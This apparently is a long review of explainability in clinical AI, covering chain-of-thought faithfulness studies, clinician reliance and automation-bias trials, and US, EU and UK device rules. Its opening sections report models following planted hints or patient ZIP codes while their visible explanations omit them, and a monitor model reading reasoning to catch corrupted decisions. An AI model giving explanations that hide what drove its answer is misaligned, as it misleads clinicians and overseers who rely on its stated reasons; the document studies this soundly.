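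Models disclose much less in their visible answers than in the reasoning that precedes them. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. For GPT-OSS-120B, none of 819 visible answers contained them. The search probably exaggerates the gap because it included ordinary words such as "consistent" and "source", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer.

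*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints, which are artificial. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different arguments for each. Reasoning models were more faithful here too, though not perfectly.

### Hints in medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When a hint in the prompt named a wrong option as correct, the models chose it 74%, 80% and 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these runs, and the other two models' almost never did.

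In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a pattern in the position of the correct answers could sway a model without appearing in its reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues did not reproduce this effect. When they gave their models three examples in which B was always correct, the models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases.

A medical record may well contain a mistaken finding or another doctor's wrong diagnosis, but it wouldn't include a sentence like "the correct answer is option B". Linzmayer and Elhadad therefore compared two kinds of misleading sentence on 8,627 medical questions. One kind gave false clinical evidence for a wrong answer, and the other only asserted the answer. They measured disclosure on a subset of 1,153 questions.

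| Model | Chose the wrong answer: false evidence | Chose the wrong answer: bare assertion | Visible answer omits the sentence: false evidence | Visible answer omits the sentence: bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the false evidence did, and the visible answers mentioned it less often. When an answer didn't mention an assertion, the model had followed it 61% to 88% of the time. An assertion from an authority made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong answer 71 percentage points more often, compared with 4 points when the same assertion came from the patient.

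The reasoning mentioned the misleading sentence much more often, in 81% to 98% of cases. At a 5% false-alarm rate, another language model caught 78% of corrupted decisions by reading an open model's reasoning with guidance on what to look for. It never caught more than 32% from the visible answers. Reading the reasoning is therefore a useful safeguard, but a hospital that uses a closed model may not be able to do it.

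### Editing or cutting the reasoning

Reasoning that mentions every influence might still have no effect on the answer. To test this, researchers edit the reasoning. In the headache case, they could replace "blurred vision" with "normal vision" in the model's reasoning and let the model continue. The patient's message would still mention blurred vision, so a less urgent recommendation would show that the model had followed its reasoning over the message.

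Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, ran a test like this on two models that answer questions about medical scans. They changed one clinical detail in the model's reasoning, such as left to right, and used another language model to work out which answer the edited reasoning implied. The score is:

score = answers that change to the implied answer / edits that imply a different answer

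Requiring a particular answer matters because any disruption might change an answer at random. LLaVA-Med scored 73.5% and MedGemma 61.6%, so the reasoning usually affected the answer. Edits to the side of the body had the least effect in both models, which is worrying because confusing left and right can be dangerous.

The scores also depended on how the models received the edit. When Bhowal and Mahanta presented the same text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med scored only 33.3% and MedGemma 55.9%. A low score on that version of the test may therefore reflect the delivery more than the reasoning. Even the higher scores come from cases where the reasoning was made to conflict with the scan. They show that the reasoning can decide an answer, but the model may not need it when the two agree.

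Researchers can also test the reasoning by shortening it. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. Stopping the reasoning early shows whether the first part was sufficient to reach the answer, while deleting a single step shows whether that step was necessary. A step may have been useful even if deleting it doesn't change the answer, because another step may repeat it.

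Much of the reasoning that models write is unnecessary. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) showed that the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B could be read from their activations long before the written reasoning revealed them. Stopping at that point cut the text by up to 80% on easy recall questions and up to 30% on hard science questions, with similar accuracy. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found a sharp transition in several families of reasoning models, often within a single step, after which further reasoning left the probability of the answer unchanged. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimated that over 30% of the steps Kimi-K2.6 wrote on maths problems had almost no effect on its answer.

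Text that a model writes after it has reached an answer is in effect a justification, even if the text appears before the visible answer. For a model, making a routine diagnosis may be more like recalling a fact than solving a hard science problem. If so, much of the reasoning a clinician reads could be justification for an answer the model had already reached.

A misleading sentence can also influence a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it, so a reader who looks only for a mention will miss the effect. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 pieces of reasoning in which R1-14B had followed a misleading sentence without mentioning it. They cut each one off at various points, added the first part to the same question without the misleading sentence, and sampled new answers. The wrong answer typically reached a 50% probability about a third of the way through the reasoning when the sentence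 gave false evidence, and almost three quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion.

### Changing a fact about the patient

The third test changes the case and compares the effect on the answer with the stated reasons. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used 30 exam questions about patients. They removed one fact at a time, collected 50 responses to each version and calculated:

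effect of a fact = Σ p′(y) log [p′(y) / p(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, p′(y) is its probability without the fact, and the sum is over all answers. If removing a fact changed a model's probabilities for two answers from 50–50 to 88–12, the effect would be about 0.33. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects of the facts and how often the explanations cite them.

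The scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with wide margins of error. One question described a 19-year-old woman, apparently with an eating disorder, who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

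These models are now old, but Afolabi and colleagues ran a simpler version of the test on newer ones. They asked for up to five steps of reasoning, each with a quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again, which changed the answer only about 10% of the time. This is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, since exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis.

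The paper also reports that removing the quotations corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. But the two groups differ greatly in size, because the models had got only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrong. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points without the quotations, so the quoted facts were of some use.

For the headache case, Wong changed only the patient's circumstances. Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room 23% of the time for a patient from one of the "nicer postcodes" and 73% for one in public housing, although it rated the severity almost identically. When only the US ZIP code differed, across six pairs of areas, it recommended the emergency room for 75.1% of patients from the poorer areas and 63.7% from the richer ones. None of 2,100 responses to prompts with a ZIP code gave income, cost or location as a reason.

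The response format that Wong lists puts the reasons after the recommendation, so they probably justify it after the fact. Reasoning written before the recommendation might have revealed more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini showed no reliable ZIP code effect, but this is only limited reassurance. The size of the reported gaps and p-values implies that each model gave nearly the same recommendation every time, which left little room for an effect to appear.

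A written reason that omits a patient attribute, such as race, is misleading only if the attribute affected the model's answer. A model can also change its answer when the prompt stays the same, so researchers need to measure that variation first. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an audit in which a clinical system chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated pairs. The paper's own study varied race and sex in pain cases across 24 model configurations, and none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. The older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 had shown differences in pain treatment between such groups. The new result is firm for pain ratings but weaker for opioid prescriptions, where the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

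Results differ for other attributes and tasks. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues that presented 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, to nine models. The paper reports that the models more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automated the search for unstated influences and found that gender and race affected hiring decisions without appearing in the models' reasoning. Developers therefore need to test the model they intend to use on the task they intend it for.

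An explanation can omit one influence on a model's answer and still describe the others well, so hint tests don't fully measure how informative it is. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used forward simulation, a test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. It gave a predictor a model's assessment of one patient, with the model's reasons, and asked how the model would assess a slightly different patient. The explanations helped to predict the model's behaviour.

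### Checking a citation

A clinician can check a citation without knowing how the model reached its answer. If a model cites a guideline to support sending the headache patient to the emergency room, the clinician can check whether the guideline exists, is described accurately and applies to this patient. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) automates part of this check, with separate codes for invented sources, misrepresented real sources and wrong identifiers.

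*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) splits each response into individual medical statements, downloads the cited pages and has a language model judge whether any of them supports each statement. GPT-4 with web search cited real pages, but in nearly half of its responses at least one statement lacked support. Requiring support for every statement is a strict standard. If each statement independently had a 90% chance of being supported, only 48% of seven-statement responses would pass. The study's results are from 2024 and may not describe current models.

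A sound citation doesn't show that the model used the source. Gemini could have cited the same headache guideline to patients from rich and poor areas while their ZIP codes changed its recommendation. But the citation would still have helped a patient from a rich area whom Gemini had told to book an appointment. If the guideline called for urgent assessment, anyone who opened it would have seen that the advice was wrong, even without knowing that the ZIP code had influenced it.

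## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Researchers can judge heat maps, importance scores, written reasons and citations by whether they help clinicians make better decisions. A useful explanation should make clinicians more likely to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, a pattern researchers call appropriate reliance. Experiments so far offer some evidence that explanations help clinicians accept correct advice, but little evidence that they help clinicians reject incorrect advice.

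### Measuring reliance

To measure reliance, researchers need cases with a known answer, and some of the advice has to be wrong. They record how often people follow correct advice (A) and how often people reach the right answer despite wrong advice (O). If a share p of the advice is correct, overall accuracy is:

accuracy = p × A + (1 − p) × O

In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised participants' accuracy when the advice was right (A) from 69.9% to 74.6%. Their accuracy when the advice was wrong (O) went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. If the advice were right 80% of the time, overall accuracy would rise from 63.9% to 67.2%. Participants followed the advice more often, but they did not get better at telling good advice from bad. With these figures, following the advice more often improves overall accuracy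 whenever the advice is right more than about a third of the time.

An overall accuracy score can therefore hide how an explanation affects decisions, and ratings of trust or satisfaction are an even less reliable measure. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), kidney specialists and obstetricians used a system that showed a patient's changing risk and a list of important features. They felt more confident and found the work less demanding, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as before. Ratings can also understate the influence of AI advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway.

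Few studies collect enough data to separate these effects. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 heart studies in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11% relied on feedback from health professionals. Only five of the trials and similar studies reviewed in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* measured clinicians' performance, decisions and attitudes together. In that review, whether the AI was correct had one of the most consistent effects on the results.

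### Heat maps from a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested heat maps on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the participants also saw heat maps.

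Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the estimated benefit of heat maps was 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. But even a 7.2-point benefit would offset less than two thirds of the harm.

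This was a favourable test for heat maps, because they showed what was wrong with the model. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) describes a model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, with heat maps that highlighted low bone density. In an example from the University of Michigan's version of the article, the patient did not have pneumonia and the highlighted areas were outside the lungs, but some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. They may not realise that highlighted bones mean the model is responding to the patient's age.

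Other studies of explanations for single cases also found that accuracy and over-reliance can rise together. Haas and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists with heat maps were more accurate than those with an unexplained model, but overruled the model's mistakes less often. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians' trust and accuracy increased in a pilot study, and that the UK expert group that reviewed it worried about over-reliance.

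*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports more hopeful results for genetic syndromes that doctors can recognise from a patient's face. Adding explanations to the AI's answer made little difference to accuracy. But with an explanation, participants' confidence fell more after a wrong prediction (by 0.154, compared with 0.056 without) and rose more after a correct one (by 0.409, compared with 0.296). Good explanations should affect confidence in this way, but the margins of error were large.

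### Annotations and reasons that doctors recognise

Clinicians have to work out what a coloured region on a heat map means, so researchers have also tried marks and words that doctors already use. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians eight chest X-rays with written advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a radiologist. Some X-rays also had marks showing where the condition was visible.

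In the six of eight cases that could be analysed, marks improved the accuracy of doctors in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7% (p = 0.042) and that of radiologists by 3.4% (p = 0.120). A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other is not evidence that the groups differ, although the paper's title emphasises the benefit to non-specialists. On the hardest X-ray, the marks seemed to help radiologists as well.

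All the advice in this experiment was correct, so anything that persuaded doctors to follow it would have improved their scores. The experiment can't show whether a mark in the wrong place would have persuaded them too. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier evidence that explanations of individual cases increase reliance on advice even when the advice is wrong.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that gives reasons in dermatologists' own terms (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*). With a heat map, by contrast, a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted area may wrongly assume that the system used it. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* reports that 116 clinicians took part. With this system, their confidence in their diagnoses and their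 trust in the AI were significantly higher than with an AI that gave no reasons.

Higher confidence is useful only if the diagnoses are accurate enough to justify it. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* then measured accuracy while tracking the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images. Balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight, was 2.8 percentage points higher with AI that gave reasons than with AI that didn't, or roughly one more correct diagnosis in every 36 images. Dermatologists looked at more points in the image when they disagreed with the system, so they were apparently checking its advice to some extent. But a gain this small could come entirely from following correct advice more often.

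Some trials cannot isolate the effect of the explanation. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control patients' lung cancer, first alone and then with a model's predictions and the SHAP scores explaining them. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, but nobody saw the predictions without the scores, so the predictions alone might have produced the improvement.

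### Step-by-step reasons from a language model

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, ran a randomised trial of written reasons with 101 US radiologists. Each typed a diagnosis for 20 cases, which consisted of a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. The team randomly assigned them to one of four groups:

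- no AI
- an answer from GPT-4, with little or no explanation
- GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses in order, with a short justification for each
- a single diagnosis from GPT-4 with step-by-step reasons

Spitzer and colleagues showed radiologists GPT-4's output without correcting its mistakes. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only an answer (0.3 to 14.2). The other two output formats were not reliably better than no AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was right.

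Their detailed results only partly support this. GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasons (80% of cases right) than when it gave a plain answer (75%), and this alone could account for much of the difference between the two groups. The advantage of step-by-step reasons remained after the team adjusted for GPT-4's correctness. It was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, although this also removed cases where the format might have mattered most.

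The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list, it counts only GPT-4's first choice.

| GPT-4's output | Answer only | List of five | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
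| Diagnosis and explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists given step-by-step reasons followed it about as often as those given only an answer. The reasons seemed to prevent errors only when compared with the list. Even that advantage is uncertain, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases with step-by-step reasons, five with the plain answer and seven with the list.

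Radiologists also followed 94.0% of correct diagnoses when the step-by-step reasons for them were wrong. They probably checked the diagnosis against the scan more than they checked the reasoning. That is sensible when treating a single patient, but it means they would rarely notice an unfaithful explanation. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than every group of radiologists, so simply deferring to it more often would have raised their scores.

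The effect of written explanations seems to depend on the reader's expertise. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, some of which used explanations from a language model. These explanations increased automation bias in lay people, while experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice.

Some evidence is more favourable to explanations in general. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites a clinician study in which explanations improved a combined score for accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But only 11 of the review's 57 studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and three of those 11 also found signs of over-reliance or related biases.

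### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement would have been better. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

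People defer more when advice is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. An explanation might therefore reduce automation bias if it made the advice easier to check, for example by pointing to a blood result the clinician could look up. A longer argument for the same conclusion might just give the clinician more to check.

Training in how language models work does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

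Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% when all the AI recommendations were error-free and 73.3% when those for three cases were flawed, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from those three cases, scores on them fell by about 28 points. Using the recommendations was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants used them.

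### Remedies for automation bias

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the proposed remedies into those that help people judge an AI system's reliability and those that make people consider the evidence themselves. Showing uncertainty belongs to the first group and has the best recent trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a numerical accuracy rating. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

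This is better evidence than there is for most explanations, because half of the advice was wrong. The physicians saw both additions together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light was also closer to a second opinion than to an explanation. Other models may easily detect an error planted by a researcher, but they might make the same mistakes as ChatGPT when the errors are its own, and the light would then be green for wrong advice.

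A second remedy is to ask clinicians for their own view before showing them the AI's. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2021 finding that people often deferred even to wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to stop and think. But clinicians who form their own view first may also resist correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards. In the lung cancer study, however, physicians committed to an answer first and still became more accurate with the model's help. This remedy may raise O in the formula above while lowering A, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong.

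A third proposal, called evaluative AI, is to present evidence for and against competing diagnoses and let the clinician choose. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Adde and colleagues, 2025) followed a hospital team for 18 months as it developed a system to predict cerebral palsy in infants. Clinicians trusted the system when they could compare its predictions with their own assessments, and did not need a detailed explanation of how it worked. This supports evaluative AI as a way to gain trust, but the study did not test whether clinicians made better decisions.

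The radiology trial tested a related design, a list of five diagnoses, with poor results. Radiologists followed the list's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where that choice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list can seem complete and discourage people from looking beyond it. However, the list ranked the diagnoses, which amounts to a recommendation. A fair test of evaluative AI would drop the ranking and show the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

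### What clinicians ask for

Interview studies show that clinicians want more than the reasons for a single prediction. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The interviewees wanted to know which patients the model had learned from, to judge whether it applied to the patient being treated. They also asked for performance figures more clinically relevant than the AUC, and for specific warnings about when not to use the model.

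The same paper gives the example of INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have finished treatment intended to cure them. Researchers found a case in which it had guided the choice of initial treatment instead, and the recommendations were inadequate. A list of important features would probably not have revealed the mistake, because the features could all have been reasonable. A clear statement of which patients the tool was for might have prevented it.

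Clinicians also ask for explanations of individual cases. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (2025) reviewed 22 studies, most of them qualitative, and found that health professionals mainly emphasised case-specific reasons and visual aids such as heat maps. They also wanted systems that fit into their existing work. Haas and colleagues showed 15 heart professionals three explanations of the same prediction. Most preferred SHAP because its chart was easy to read. They valued counterfactuals, which show which changes would alter the prediction, for guiding action, and found simple if-then rules too superficial.

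These preferences only weakly predict what improves decisions. Heat maps are popular, but they did little to reduce the errors clinicians made with Jabbour and colleagues' biased model. The copilot that listed important features raised confidence but not accuracy. Researchers have done much less to test the effect of showing clinicians validation data, though the traffic-light trial came close by showing physicians ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.

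Clinicians' worries match the trials better than their requests do. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about errors that an AI presents confidently. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes usually show, for instance through an examination they left out or uncertainty in their voice, but that a junior doctor may not feel able to question a confident AI.

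### From vignettes to patients

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials in this area use short written cases. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question, repeat an examination or order a test, and any of these might expose bad advice. But doctors in a clinic are short of time, and the 2026 review of collaboration studies linked time pressure to over-reliance. Written cases could therefore make clinicians look more or less vulnerable to bad advice than they are. The radiology trial measured only a single session, so it could not show whether people learn a system's weaknesses over months of use.

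The share of wrong advice in these experiments is artificial as well. It was zero in Gaube and colleagues' study, 30% in the main part of the mammography experiment and 50% in both trials with planted ChatGPT errors. Average results depend heavily on this share. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, clinicians gained 2.9 points from standard predictions without heat maps and lost 11.3 from biased ones. On those figures, the AI would help on average if fewer than one case in five came from the biased model. With heat maps, the limit would be about one in three, but the trial was too small to establish that heat maps raise it.

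Errors may be much rarer in practice than in these trials. Clinicians would then get wrong advice about fewer patients, but they might also check the advice less. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions to build this kind of trust, and a system in daily use could give hundreds in a row.

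## What medical device regulators require

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom want companies to explain parts of their clinical AI, although trials have so far given them little reason to rely on explanations to protect patients from wrong advice. They mostly ask for information an outsider can check, such as the software's purpose, the data it needs, which patients it was tested on, and how well it performed on them. None expressly asks companies to identify the features their networks have learned.

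| Rules | Who receives the explanation | What it has to cover | Features inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exclusion for decision support | Clinician | Inputs, development data, validation results, how the logic applied to the patient | Not mentioned |
| US rules for image-analysis devices | Regulator and user | Main parts of the algorithm (regulator); performance and limits (user) | Not mentioned |
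| EU device law | Independent assessor and user | Purpose, performance and risks | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Hospital, its staff and the assessor | How to interpret and oversee the output | Only an unclear reference to "parameters" |
| UK guidance | Developers, regulators, clinicians and patients | Important factors behind an output, where possible | Not mentioned |

### Decision support that is not a device

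The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In December 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support from this definition. The exclusion covers software that meets all four of these criteria:

1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
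2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from general sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

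The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January with a minor correction, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The criteria are law, but the guidance only gives the agency's current thinking, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways. Software that meets all four criteria does not need FDA clearance, so developers have a commercial reason to explain their software.

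### What "independently review the basis" means

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give clinicians the following:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs as input, with instructions for obtaining it and the quality it must have
- a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
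- relevant information about the particular patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs

The description of the data should let clinicians judge whether the data represent their patients. The agency also thinks it helps to show how the logic applied to the patient, for example by matching the patient's details to the criteria in a guideline. Developers should provide this information even if the algorithm is complex or secret, but they should put the most useful details first and avoid overloading clinicians.

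In one example that meets the criterion, a tool uses the age and average daily steps of a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) to suggest follow-up options, such as an office visit or a chest CT. The clinician sees the inputs and their dates, a summary of how the algorithm uses them, and a comparison with similar patients in the database. The tool also warns the clinician if step counts are missing for some days or vary a lot.

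A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails, although its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and its labelling clearly describes its purpose, users and patients. The FDA gives three reasons:

- Clinicians cannot tell which information the tool takes from the medical record or the radiologist's report.
- They do not know whether the developer kept the development and validation data separate, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity.
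- They cannot see which key variables influenced the recommendations.

The third reason is the closest the guidance comes to requiring an explanation of a single prediction. But the FDA doesn't describe how developers should identify the key variables, or ask for evidence that these variables produced the recommendation. A list of Shapley values might be enough, although it can hide interactions between variables. The agency says some developers may need usability testing, which would show whether clinicians understand the explanation, but not whether it is faithful to the model.

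"Basis" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the evidence that supports a recommendation or the process that produced it. Most of the FDA's examples fit the first meaning better. One acceptable tool ranks chemotherapy drugs and identifies the clinical studies that most closely match the patient. A similar tool for depression is not acceptable because it does not identify the closest studies or provide the full reports. An oncologist could use the studies to judge whether a drug was suitable, even if the software had ranked it first for some other reason. A reviewer who checked only the supporting evidence could miss an influence like the ZIP code in Wong's triage experiment.

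The guidance contains no requirements for learned features. It does say that recommendations should be based on information whose meaning clinicians can understand for themselves, but its examples concern inputs, data and studies. A neural network that uses ordinary blood results could therefore meet the fourth criterion even if nobody could say what any of its units represent.

### Images and urgent decisions

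Software that analyses medical images, such as a chest X-ray classifier, fails the first criterion, so it remains a device even if its developer can fully explain every prediction. The FDA counts CT scans, pathology slides and skin photographs as medical images, along with any other picture that software analyses for a medical purpose.

Small changes to a product can therefore bring it under FDA oversight. The table shows pairs of tools from the agency's examples. The tools on the left are outside that oversight only if they also meet the remaining conditions.

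| Outside FDA oversight in practice | Under FDA oversight | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a report and diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image | Image |
| Suggests next steps from blood glucose laboratory results | Checks a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes for low blood sugar | Repeated signal and urgency |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
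| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |

The first criterion roughly distinguishes between software that uses findings people have already put into words and software that extracts its own features from raw images or signals. This may be a reasonable way to decide which products need review, but developers of image networks, whose features are often the hardest to understand, gain nothing under this exclusion by making those features easier to understand.

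Urgent uses fail the fourth criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A sepsis alarm therefore counts as a device, even if it uses only ordinary medical records and lists every factor behind the alert. The agency adds that time pressure increases automation bias, which is consistent with trials in which clinicians followed wrong advice.

### What changed from 2022

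FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January 2026 revision of the agency's clinical decision support software guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington compared it with the 2022 version in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) and found no fundamental shift towards deregulation.

The main change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. In 2022, the agency interpreted the third criterion to require a list of options, even when only one was clinically appropriate. It still interprets the law this way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules in such cases if the software meets the other criteria. Covington points out that the agency does not explain how developers should decide that only one option is appropriate.

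The old preference for lists may not have been safer. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses more often when it gave a ranked list than when it gave a single answer, though there were few such cases.

The FDA also moved its objection to time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth. This answered critics who could not find the limit in the wording of the third criterion, but the same software is still regulated. The January reissue only removed two leftover references to time-critical decisions, and developers still have no definition of the term.

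The new guidance lists AI and machine learning among the methods that developers might need to describe, and its mammogram example involves a trained algorithm, so Covington exaggerates slightly in calling it silent on AI. But it does not directly address medical chatbots. The agency repeatedly asks for recommendations based on "well-understood and accepted sources", and a chatbot developer would find it hard to show that every answer meets this condition.

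### What cleared devices disclose

Software that still counts as a device must meet FDA requirements that vary by type of product. The federal rule for medical image analysers covers software that marks possible disease, such as lung nodules on X-rays. Developers must give the FDA a detailed description of the algorithm's inputs, outputs, major components and limitations. They must also tell users which patients the software is intended for and in which situations it may fail, and give them a detailed summary of its test results.

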